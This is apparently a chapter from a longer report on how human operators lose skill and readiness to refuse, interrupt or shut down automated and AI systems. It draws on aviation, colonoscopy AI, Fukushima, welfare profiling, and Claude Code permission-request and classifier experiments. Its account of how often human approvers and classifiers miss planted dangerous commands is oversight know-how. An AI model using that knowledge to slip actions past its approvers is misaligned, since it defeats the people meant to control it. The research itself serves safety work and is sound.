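Unlike the idle participants in forgetting experiments, operators of automated systems watch a machine do the task every working day. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how this affects skill, using ordinary cockpit automation rather than AI. They put sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator at a NASA research centre and removed the automation piece by piece. Each pilot had a copilot who carried out orders but, on the experimenters' instructions, never pointed out a problem.

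The pilots still flew well by hand, although only two of the sixteen said they even sometimes practised with both the autopilot and its guidance display off. Flying this way on the way in to the airport, they left the assigned course in only one of 48 cases. They strayed from the assigned speed in seven of 48 cases, compared with four when the autopilot was flying, and from the assigned altitude in five, compared with one.

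The pilots did worse at navigating without the flight computer. All sixteen had learned to navigate by radio beacon, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Three pilots descended below the minimum altitude, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error.

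The exercise ended with a missed approach, the procedure a crew flies after breaking off a landing. This was the closest the study came to testing an interruption procedure. Six of the sixteen pilots failed to fly the published heading, even though it was on the chart they had with them. Casner and colleagues attribute the more serious errors to pilots not consulting the chart often enough. A written procedure helps only if people consult it at the right moment, and the habit of doing so can also fade.

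The experimenters also created three instrument faults after secretly disabling the usual warnings for them. With one exception, every pilot remarked on every fault. When the altimeter lagged, all sixteen commented on it, but only eleven checked it against the other altimeters, and twelve strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became false, fifteen pilots flew on until the stall warning went off. Half of them set it off four times or more, and one set it off thirteen times. In terms of the six steps of an interruption, the pilots noticed the problem but struggled to judge what to do about it.

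Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing and lose them if they don't. That is plausible, but with sixteen pilots it is hard to rule out that the weaker ones were both more distractible and more error-prone to begin with. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better with the faults than those who didn't.

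The study has a larger weakness as evidence of fading, because Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and some may never have been good at diagnosing faults. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, whose 1971 paper Casner and colleagues summarise, trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying and tested them four months later. The pilots' control of the aircraft had held up well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which ones they had done and recognising abnormal situations. American rules reflect this difference. Pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments.

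Casner and colleagues mainly measured task skill, though the missed approach also gave a little evidence of how well pilots remembered the procedure. They did not set out to measure readiness to act, but the few pilots who drifted off the landing path recognised it quickly and broke off the landing immediately. In real operations, as noted earlier, pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches. People who know that an examiner is watching tend to follow the rules, so a test can show that operators are able to interrupt a system without showing that they would.

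### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most discussed evidence on AI specifically comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor uses a camera to look through the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

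Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the tool was automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations from the three months before it arrived with examinations done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

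The later group of patients was somewhat younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more often male, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower once the doctors had been exposed to AI. They could not adjust so easily for workload. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Doctors doing nearly twice as many examinations may look less carefully at each, whether or not they have used AI. The study had no comparison group of centres that became busier without getting the tool, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

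It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill. They had been in practice for 27.6 years on average, and three months is a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have changed how they watched the screen. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori mention research suggesting that doctors engage less visually with the picture during colonoscopy when AI is helping. A habit of waiting for the AI's marker could carry over to procedures without AI. In one of those letters, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors get less practice at the part the tool does well and give their attention to other parts. They regard this as harmful only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the AI is absent or misleading. That is a large exception, because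 it includes the occasions when someone has to refuse the AI's output or switch it off. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

The nearest thing to a replication is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026). The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. That share went from 28.3% before AI to 27.2% after its removal among the six experienced doctors, and from 31.9% to 36.3% among the seven inexperienced ones. Neither change was statistically significant. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

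The Norwegian result weakens the case for lasting damage, but the two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after the AI has gone. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so the loss may have been confined to less serious growths. The Norwegian count excluded the smallest polyps and could have missed a similar loss. The experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate had not risen while they used AI, which suggests that they didn't rely on it much and so had little to unlearn. The confidence interval for this group is also wide enough to include a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%.

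Other evidence is mixed. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, although the doctors may simply have been improving with experience over that time. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at six endoscopists and reported that those who trained with AI did better later, but this concerns learning a skill rather than keeping one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, October 2026) reviewed AI's effects on doctors' reasoning and classed the Polish result as a signal, its label for findings that rest on a single study or a design open to other explanations. The review's nine main studies do not include the Norwegian trial, which would have strengthened the caution.

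All the colonoscopy studies measured unaided performance, which depends on both skill and attention. None required the doctors to reject a wrong marking or turn the tool off, so the studies are only indirect evidence about refusal and shutdown.

### When a machine shares the job of stopping

One experiment, reported in *Shared control impairs cognitive control* (Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues, 2025), did measure stopping. It tested response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action that has just become inappropriate. Psychologists usually test this in people who alone are responsible for stopping. Here, participants had an AI partner that often stopped the action for them but sometimes failed to, somewhat like a partly automated car. They became significantly slower to stop, even when the AI did not intervene.

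This experiment measured readiness to act, and it suggests that readiness can decline simply because a machine usually does the stopping. Participants didn't have to remember a procedure, and none had gone years without using one. The reactions measured take a fraction of a second, which matters a great deal when braking a car. The experiment can't show whether a clinical lead who has all afternoon to decide about suspending a tool would slow down in a similar way.

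An automatic stop can be worth having even if it makes people worse at stopping dangerous events. Suppose, using invented figures, that people working alone stop 80% of these events in time. An automatic stop is then added that catches 90%, and the people, now less alert, catch only half of the rest. The share of events that go unstopped falls from 20% to 5%. But if the people had been stopping 95% on their own, catching half of the rest would leave that share at 5%, and catching fewer than half would make the combination worse than the people alone. Automatic stops are therefore most likely to backfire where people were already very good at stopping dangerous events.

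Taking back control of a partly automated car is similar to refusing an AI's output and carrying on by hand. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers on how people work with automation, much of it not AI. It reports that people may take longer to resume control when they feel no time pressure, and that they respond more slowly when they are busy with something else. Both conditions are common in offices. An AI agent that sends customers slightly wrong letters creates no sense of emergency, and the person responsible for it is probably doing other work.

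However, readiness to act doesn't always decline as machines improve. In one laboratory experiment covered in the same review, people working with automation far more capable than themselves felt that they were contributing too little and intervened more often than they needed to. Some operators may interfere with a good system because they are bored or want to be useful. This is a different problem from failing to stop a bad system, but an organisation that responds by discouraging interference could end up with both.

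In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth expects readiness to fall among people who mostly approve what an AI has already done, and calls the effect "vigilance atrophy". Language models might make it worse because their fluent explanations and sensible-sounding caveats may make the person checking them feel that somebody is already keeping watch. Hallsworth argues for this but does not measure it. The essay also quotes an Anthropic employee who worried less about losing skills than about becoming unable to supervise AI safely without them.

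### What follows for a stop that nobody uses

When shutdown takes a single labelled button, operators have almost nothing to forget, so the weak point will be their readiness to use it. Shutting down an AI agent with accounts at several companies is mostly mental work in which accuracy matters more than speed, and both features are associated with faster forgetting in the 1998 review. Operators who correct the AI's outputs daily still exercise some of their judgement, although those who correct only obvious errors may not exercise much.

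Losing skill at a task can also change whether stopping the AI is the right decision. Suppose a colonoscopy tool develops a fault, and doctors using it now find adenomas in only 25% of patients. If they can find them in 28.4% of patients unaided, as the Polish doctors did before AI arrived, they should turn the tool off. But patients are better off with the faulty tool running if the doctors' unaided rate has dropped to 22.4%. People who sense that the clinic no longer has a good enough fallback will have reason to hesitate, even if they remember how to switch the tool off.

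These inferences rest on analogy, because none of the studies described above tested them directly. To do that, researchers would have to teach operators to shut down a working AI system, keep them away from the control for six months, a year or two years, and then stage a fault without warning. Each interval would need a separate group, because each test also gives people practice. The researchers would need to record whether each operator noticed the fault, found the stop, used it in time and checked the result. They could also give half of the operators written instructions to see how much of the loss came from forgetting. For now, an organisation whose staff last used the shutdown two years ago should assume that they will need written instructions and that these may not be enough.

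## What is lost when operators leave

Someone who has forgotten how to stop an AI system can recover much of that knowledge through practice. In *Physician Learning and Forgetting*, Fitzgerald, Gupta and Schwab studied American military surgeons who had been away on combat deployments. Readmission rates rose by 48% in the first two months after a surgeon came back, but within six months the surgeon was performing as well as before. But an operator who joins a team five years after it last shut its system down never had that knowledge to recover.

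The team may still have written instructions, but experienced operators know a lot that was never written down. Suppose an insurer's instructions for its claims agent say to press Stop and wait for the status to change. Someone who has done this knows that the count of paid claims keeps rising for about four minutes, because payments already approved are still going through. They also know which engineer to ring in the evening, when nobody answers the supplier's emergency number. A newcomer who sees the count rise may decide that the stop has failed and cut the power to a server that other departments need.

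In *Organizational Continuity and Human-Centered AI*, Dieguez and Barreto warn that small firms adopting AI may get better at keeping information while losing the ability to interpret it, because a few experienced people often hold most of the firm's unwritten knowledge. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens.

### How quickly the witnesses disappear

A simple model shows how fast turnover can remove the people who have used a path. If a share q of operators leaves each year and newcomers replace them, the share of current staff who were there when somebody last used the path, t years ago, is

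(1 − q)^t.

The chance that a crew of k people, picked at random, contains nobody who was there is

(1 − (1 − q)^t)^k.

With 20% annual turnover, 33% of the staff were there five years ago and 11% were there ten years ago. A crew of four has a 20% chance of including nobody who was there five years ago and a 63% chance of including nobody who was there ten years ago. The table also covers a lower and a higher turnover rate, so managers of content moderators, security analysts or remote vehicle operators can use the row closest to their own team's rate.

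| Yearly turnover | Staff present at last use, 5 years ago | Crew of four with nobody who was | Staff present at last use, 10 years ago | Crew of four with nobody who was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 3% | 35% | 18% |
| 20% | 33% | 20% | 11% | 63% |
| 40% | 8% | 72% | 0.6% | 98% |

The model optimistically assumes that the whole staff took part last time. If only one crew in five was on duty and annual turnover is 20%, the chance that a crew of four contains no witness after five years is 76%. The model also assumes that the number of staff is constant. If a team grows by 20% a year, only 40% of its members will have been there five years earlier, even if nobody leaves. Lopez and Suñé describe a similar dilution in a case study of a firm whose productivity fell as it hired inexperienced workers, even though its total production experience kept growing.

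Another assumption is that everyone is equally likely to leave. Suppose instead that half the staff never leave and the other half turn over at 40% a year, so average turnover is still 20%. After five years, 54% of the staff are witnesses, and a random crew of four has only a 5% chance of lacking one. But if the permanent half work days and the others work nights, a night crew has a 72% chance of lacking one. An organisation can therefore have plenty of experienced people but none on duty when the system fails.

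Many people can also leave at once, with the longest-serving going first. In Government Executive's *Federal workforce losses are mounting, and agencies need a plan* (2025), a former personnel chief at the US tax agency wrote that the federal government expected roughly 300,000 departures, many through retirement. The commentary is not about AI, but any organisation that offers early retirement faces the same risk. In the model, if the path was last used five years ago and a fifth of the staff then leave at once, all of them witnesses, the share of witnesses falls from 33% to 13%. If the same number left at random, it would fall to 26%.

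A yearly drill for everyone changes these figures greatly, because they then depend on the time since the last drill rather than the last emergency. With 20% turnover, at most a fifth of the staff have never used the path, even on the day before the next drill. The chance that all four members of a crew are in that group is 0.2⁴, or about one in 600. An operator who works alone still has a one-in-five chance of being new, so lone operators need to practise before their first shift. Participants also learn only what the drill includes, so if it ends when someone presses the button, they still won't know what the system normally does next.

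### A cooling system that nobody on duty had seen working

The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, a nuclear reactor in Japan, was a standby system for cooling the reactor. The operators had to judge whether this rarely used safety system was working, and none of them had ever seen it work. That makes the case relevant here, although the condenser was neither AI nor a stop control, and the danger was that it would not run.

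The condenser passed steam from the reactor through pipes in a tank of water, which cooled the steam and boiled off some of the water. When it was working, steam roared sideways out of two vents on the reactor building, and static electricity could make it flash blue. According to the Japanese government inquiry's chapter *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, nobody on the Unit 1 shift had experienced this before 11 March 2011, although senior colleagues had described it to some of them.

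The earthquake struck that day at 14:46, and six minutes later Unit 1's two condensers started automatically. The condensers were cooling the reactor too fast, so the operators shut them down at 15:03, as the rules required. The operators then turned one condenser on and off by opening and closing a single valve. At about 15:37 the tsunami cut all power to the unit. The indicator lamps went out, and the operators couldn't remember whether they had left the valve open or closed. The loss of power had also triggered a safety feature designed to close the condenser's valves when a pipe breaks. For more than two and a half hours, nobody in the control room, the site's emergency centre or the company's headquarters considered that this might have happened.

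There were several signs that the condenser was not cooling the reactor. Between 16:42 and 16:56 a gauge showed the water in the reactor falling. At 17:15 engineers at the emergency centre calculated that the fuel could be exposed within an hour, but nobody there concluded that the condenser had failed. The operators did begin to suspect it and sent people to check the water in the condenser's tank, who met high radiation at the door and turned back. Nobody thought to look at the vents. According to the inquiry, one of the main reasons was that none of the operators had experienced the condenser running or had suitable training.

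At 18:18 some lamps came back on and showed two valves closed. The operators correctly guessed what had happened, opened both valves and went outside to look for steam. They couldn't see the vents from where they stood, but they saw a little steam above the building, and soon none. Fearing that the tank was running dry and that the pipes might burst, they shut the condenser down again at 18:25. The tank held enough water for hours, and was still about 65% full in October. The steam more likely stopped because two other valves, inside the reactor's containment, were wholly or mostly closed. By about 21:30 the operators had checked the written procedures, learned that the tank did not need refilling so soon, and tried the condenser again.

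INPO's *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident* (2012), a review by an American nuclear industry body, describes part of this differently. It says the operators asked the emergency centre for help, and staff there reported steam coming from the condenser, although the condenser may not have been running at the time. An observer can interpret a little steam only if they know how much to expect.

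The operators' doubts never properly reached the emergency centre. The shift supervisor rang to say that there was little steam and perhaps not enough water, but the person who took the call took this to mean that the condenser was running and needed topping up. The centre went on believing that Unit 1 was being cooled and worried more about Unit 2. It made no preparations that day to pump water into Unit 1 with fire engines.

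The operators' inexperience should not be blamed for the meltdown. The inquiry concluded that the condenser was hardly working by 18:25, so shutting it down made almost no difference. A Japanese safety organisation calculated that the reactor would not have melted down if the condenser had started within an hour of the tsunami, according to a newspaper report to which the plant's owner, TEPCO (2011), responded. But the control panel was dead during that hour, and INPO doubts that anyone could have restarted the condenser. The misjudgement probably left less time to arrange another way of cooling the reactor. Even experienced operators might have been confused in a dark control room during aftershocks, so we can't tell how much of that time they would have saved.

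The plant had tested the condenser's valves periodically, so an inspector could have confirmed that they moved. But one shift supervisor with 25 years' experience told INPO that he had never seen the condenser operate and believed it had not operated during his career. The operators trained on a simulator of Unit 4, which had no isolation condenser. Low turnover could not have solved this problem, because the condenser had apparently been idle for longer than many people's careers.

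The written procedures couldn't make up for the missing experience either. The operators read them by torchlight and found they were written for a working control panel. Instructions for stopping an AI system can have the same weakness if they require the operator to check a dashboard that runs on the same servers as the system.

### How much organisations forget

Mississippi's ambulance services provide some of the best evidence on how much organisations lose when people leave, though none of it involves AI. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) used records of about 613,000 ambulance runs for injured patients between 1991 and 2005. They counted a paramedic's earlier runs as experience and measured performance by the time from alert to hospital arrival. The services send whichever crew is near and free, so experienced paramedics don't systematically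 get the easier patients.

The firms kept about 70% of the value of their experience from one quarter to the next, so only about a quarter of it survived a year. David and Brachet could separate individual forgetting from turnover because the records identified each paramedic. About 77% of the value of a paramedic's past experience survived the quarter if the paramedic stayed, and about 37% if the paramedic left. Forgetting therefore removed 23% of the value, and departure removed another 40 percentage points. If the model holds over a full year, the firm keeps about 35% when the paramedic stays and 2% when the paramedic leaves. David and Brachet estimate that turnover accounts for about 62% of organisational forgetting when a complete novice replaces an average paramedic.

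That figure depends on the controls used. It comes from the version of the analysis with the most controls, and in the simplest version that allows for differences between areas, the two losses are nearly equal (26 and 24 units). The practical effect was also modest, with 50% more experience cutting only about 40 seconds from an average of 36 minutes. Paramedics made about 18 such runs every three months, whereas an operator may go years without shutting anything down.

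Turnover might matter less for a path that nobody uses than it did in Mississippi, because Tatel's estimates suggest that people who stay may have forgotten the steps after five years anyway. They may still remember what the system did afterwards, who was helpful and whether the boss was angry, and these memories could help them act faster. Nobody seems to have measured how long such memories last, so the shares in the table are best read as upper limits on how many people can help.

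An organisation can't judge its losses from the turnover rate alone. *When Does Employee Turnover Matter?* (Hausknecht and Holwerda, 2013) reports that earlier research had found no consistent link between total turnover and performance. The ambulance study offers one explanation, which is that turnover is the same whether a firm loses its most experienced paramedic or last month's recruit. Once David and Brachet allowed for differences between areas, rates of hiring and leaving were almost unrelated to performance. For an interruption path, counting the people on each shift who have used it would be more useful.

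How an organisation divides up its work also affects how much it loses when operators leave. Hong (2025), in *When does employee turnover matter?*, studied information technology projects at 94 US federal agencies and found that turnover did less damage where tasks were standardised and chief information officers held central authority. Hong studied projects, not emergencies, but the result suggests that an organisation might lose less if all its AI systems had the same stop procedure and the same number to ring. Newcomers who had learned to stop one system would then know most of what they need to stop the others.

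### Whether newcomers notice more

Turnover may also do some good, because long-serving staff get used to faults that a newcomer would question. An operator in their first week may ask about a warning that their colleagues have dismissed without reading for years.

The evidence comes from restaurant inspections in Florida, again without AI. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had noted on a second visit, after allowing for differences in how strict inspectors are. Jin and Lee think the likely reason is that inspectors pay more attention on a first visit. Some of the extra violations may have been trivial, and the advantage apparently fades as soon as the inspector comes back.

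These inspectors were new to the restaurant, but they already knew what a clean kitchen looks like and how to report a dirty one. A new operator of an AI system may not know what normal output looks like or how to stop the system, so the study supports rotating trained people much more than it supports high turnover.

A small gain in attention can't make up for a large loss of competence, as an invented example shows. Suppose an experienced crew notices 60% of serious faults and stops the system in 90% of those cases, so it deals with 54% of all serious faults. A crew of newcomers notices 70%, an improvement about as large as the one in Florida, but can stop the system only half the time, so it deals with 35%. To match the experienced crew, the newcomers would have to stop the system in about 77% of the cases they notice. A mixed crew, in which the newcomers notice 70% of faults and the experienced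 members stop the system in 90% of those cases, would deal with 63%, provided that the experienced members listen to the newcomers.

Rotation is most likely to help when people move one at a time between systems that are stopped in the same way, because they already know how to stop the new system and can notice things the team has grown used to. It does harm when a whole crew changes at once, or when each system has its own procedure and postings are short. With fixed two-year postings, nobody who saw a shutdown will still be on the team two years later. Teams with little turnover can get some of the benefit by borrowing a trained operator from another team for a week and asking them to list everything that looks odd before anyone tells them why it is normal.

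## Refusing an AI recommendation or a request for approval

Operators may go years without seeing the shutdown screen, but they have the chance to refuse a recommendation many times a day. The reject button usually sits beside the accept button, so people rarely forget where it is. Refusal weakens because operators get so much practice at accepting, which is the correct response to nearly every case if the system is mostly right. After a few months they may click "accept" before they have finished reading, much as Therac-25 operators came to press P. In terms of the six steps, they can still find the path, but they notice fewer problems and become less willing to act on the ones they do notice.

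Operators also get lopsided feedback. A refusal takes time, and if it was a mistake, somebody will probably complain. A wrongly accepted output usually affects another department or another person, and the operator never hears about it. Operators therefore learn that refusing causes trouble and accepting doesn't, regardless of which decisions were right.

### Polish job centres

In 2014 Polish job centres began using a computer tool to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes the tool as a simple rule-based algorithm that advised staff. That makes it ordinary automation, not AI, but the clerks were in much the same position as anyone who checks an AI's recommendations.

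According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the tool scored each person on 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a clerk chose the other sixteen from fixed lists during an interview. The resulting profile determined what help the person could apply for. About a third of unemployed people were assigned the third profile, and most of them were offered no support.

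The software allowed clerks to change the result. According to labour ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite, they did so in 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170. Nearly half of the clerks (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how, but few can have done it often. The average clerk was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, and a clerk who profiled that many and changed 0.58% of the results would have changed one or two. The typical clerk therefore had almost as little practice at changing a result as at shutting down a system, even though the option appeared in every interview.

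The procedure was one deterrent to changing a profile. Clerks had to type a justification, which the ministry could check, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all such changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by Jędrzej Niklas, attributes the low rate of changes mostly to lack of time, and also to fear of repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision. Niklas also co-wrote a report on the system for the digital rights group Panoptykon.

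Clerks did lack time. In one understaffed office, soon after the launch, they interviewed 60–70 people a day for about seven minutes each, which fills a working day. The national average was 5.2 minutes in December 2014, according to ministry statistics. If writing a justification took five minutes, which is a guess, changing a result would have roughly doubled the time spent on that person.

Clerks left the results alone even though they did not think highly of the tool. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it.

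The fixed answers gave clerks plenty of room to do this. Homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers to the question about what made it hard for the person to take up work. Clerks could choose whichever answer seemed closest, and their choice affected the score. Some also admitted to making sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the score. When a clerk steers the answers, they replace the tool's judgement with their own, but the records show an accepted result. The figure of 0.58% therefore understates how often clerks resisted the tool, although resistance did not always help the unemployed person.

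Much research attributes people's deference to machines to the limits of human attention and reasoning. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues from the Polish case that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology matter too. I find this persuasive, because training the clerks to think critically about algorithms would not have given them more time for each interview. A legal right to override the tool would also have changed little, since they could already override it.

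Poland's Supreme Audit Office later found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The scoring rules assessed women differently from men and were more likely to put single mothers, disabled people and rural residents in the third profile. Clerks who see one person at a time can't easily notice a fault like that, because each result can look reasonable by itself. The government abolished the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in law what data the tool could use.

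### Having to explain only rejections

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which migrants its officials should consider for removal, changes to bail conditions and other action. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that the tool produces recommendations by applying "business rules" that include or exclude certain conditions. By that description it is ordinary automation, though the campaign group Privacy International calls it AI.

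Privacy International obtained internal documents about the tool's design after a year of freedom-of-information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain their decision if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it. They also have more time to reverse a rejection than an acceptance.

Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a formal complaint, calls such features "design nudges" towards accepting recommendations with little scrutiny. It also covers a second tool, which recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. It estimates that the Home Office has probably used the two tools on tens of thousands of people. In a statement that Privacy International published, representatives of some of those affected said that officials sometimes accept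 IPIC's recommendations without recording reasons.

Privacy International is a party to the dispute, and these are mostly facts about the tool's design. They give officials a motive to accept recommendations too readily, but whether officials do so also depends on how often the recommendations are wrong.

The Home Office could reasonably defend asking officials to explain rejections. Explanations discourage arbitrary decisions and show the tool's developers what it gets wrong. They also take little work if rejections are rare. At the Polish rate, officials would write only 58 explanations for 10,000 cases, compared with 10,000 if they explained every decision. One compromise is to ask for reasons in a random tenth of all cases, chosen only after the official has decided. Officials would then write about 1,000 explanations, and accepting a recommendation would no longer save them work.

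### Approving an AI agent's actions

Many AI agents ask for permission before they act, so their users also have to choose whether to approve or refuse. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, used to ask by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans.

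Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex. That may well be true, but the comparison with plans doesn't establish it, because most individual commands are harmless and deserve approval. A user may also reject a sound plan because they would rather do the work another way.

The company's experiment is better evidence. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

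The testers were not risking their own work, so developers on real projects may be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. The decline over the session may also have more than one cause, since testers who got through 50 requests before the planted one may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Even so, the testers were a weak check, because they missed more than four in five clearly dangerous commands.

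Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated classifier, the basis of what it calls auto mode, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers approved 800 of those and refused six that the classifier let through. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, but only 5% of the 116 that the classifier missed.

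In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, and people who use it no longer see most permission requests. The requests return when the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session. A developer who has seen hardly any for months may then face several in a row, in a session where something unusual is happening. The developer might read them carefully because they are unfamiliar, or might have become worse at judging them. We can't tell which from the experiment, because its testers saw requests throughout.

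### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Many developers had stopped approving individual actions before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

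Anthropic interprets the trends as a change in how users supervise as they grow comfortable, although the first trend alone could suggest that they stop supervising. In this interpretation, they watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. Supervising this way could be an improvement because attention is limited. In an invented example, a developer has ten minutes to supervise a session of 200 actions, five of them risky. Dividing the time evenly gives each action three seconds, or 15 seconds in total for the risky ones. A developer who lets the other 195 run can spend two minutes on each risky action. This advantage depends on the developer recognising which five actions are risky.

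Timing is also a factor, because a permission request comes before the action, whereas an interruption may come after it. This usually matters little, since Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. But at that rate a session of 200 actions would contain one or two, so it makes sense for agents to keep asking for approval of those while people watch the rest.

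Anthropic's data are compatible with less flattering explanations, several of which the company raises itself. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Newcomers start with settings that require them to approve each action, so they can refuse when prompted and have less need to interrupt. The most experienced users are also unusual, because Anthropic's figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and those who had reached 750 sessions when it published in February must have averaged about five a day. Some of the difference may come from who these people are rather than what they learned from experience. Software is also easier to test than most work, so people may not be able to supervise agents in law or medicine this way.

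More interruptions don't necessarily mean people catch more faults. When Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 interruptions, it found that people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others interrupted because they already had what they needed or had changed their minds about the task.

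Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions probably reflects a better agent rather than a loss of vigilance.

### When faults are rare

As a system improves, its remaining faults become harder to catch, even if each is as conspicuous as before, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In a 2005 laboratory experiment that did not involve AI, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for particular objects. People missed a much larger share of the objects when few of the pictures contained one.

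Part of the explanation may be that people give up searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. But the effect can arise without any laziness, as a standard model of detection shows. Suppose each output gives an operator an impression of how wrong it looks, which we can score as a number. Correct outputs average 0, wrong ones average 2, and both vary around their average along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The operator refuses any output that scores above some threshold. If a share p of outputs is wrong, and the operator wants to make as few mistakes of either kind as possible, the best threshold is

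1 + ½ ln((1 − p) / p).

The threshold rises as faults become rarer, because a suspicious-looking output is then more likely to be correct. The table shows the results.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Share of wrong outputs refused | Share of correct outputs refused |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 17% | 0.16% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 0.005% |

The operator's ability to detect errors is the same in every row. When 2% of outputs are wrong, the operator catches 34 of the 200 errors in 10,000 cases and also refuses 16 correct outputs. The resulting refusal rate of 0.5% is close to the Polish figure, but only by coincidence.

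The model treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is seldom true. If missing a fault is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, the best threshold at a 2% error rate drops back to 1. The operator then catches 168 of the 200 errors but also refuses about 1,555 correct outputs. Managers who want operators to catch rare faults have to accept many unnecessary refusals and give operators time for them. Requiring a written justification for each refusal raises the threshold.

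In Anthropic's experiment, a tester who had just seen 50 harmless requests had good reason to expect another, and that expectation may have contributed to the decline. But the experiment did not test the low-prevalence effect, because every tester saw exactly one dangerous command and Anthropic did not vary how rare such commands were.

### What a refusal rate means

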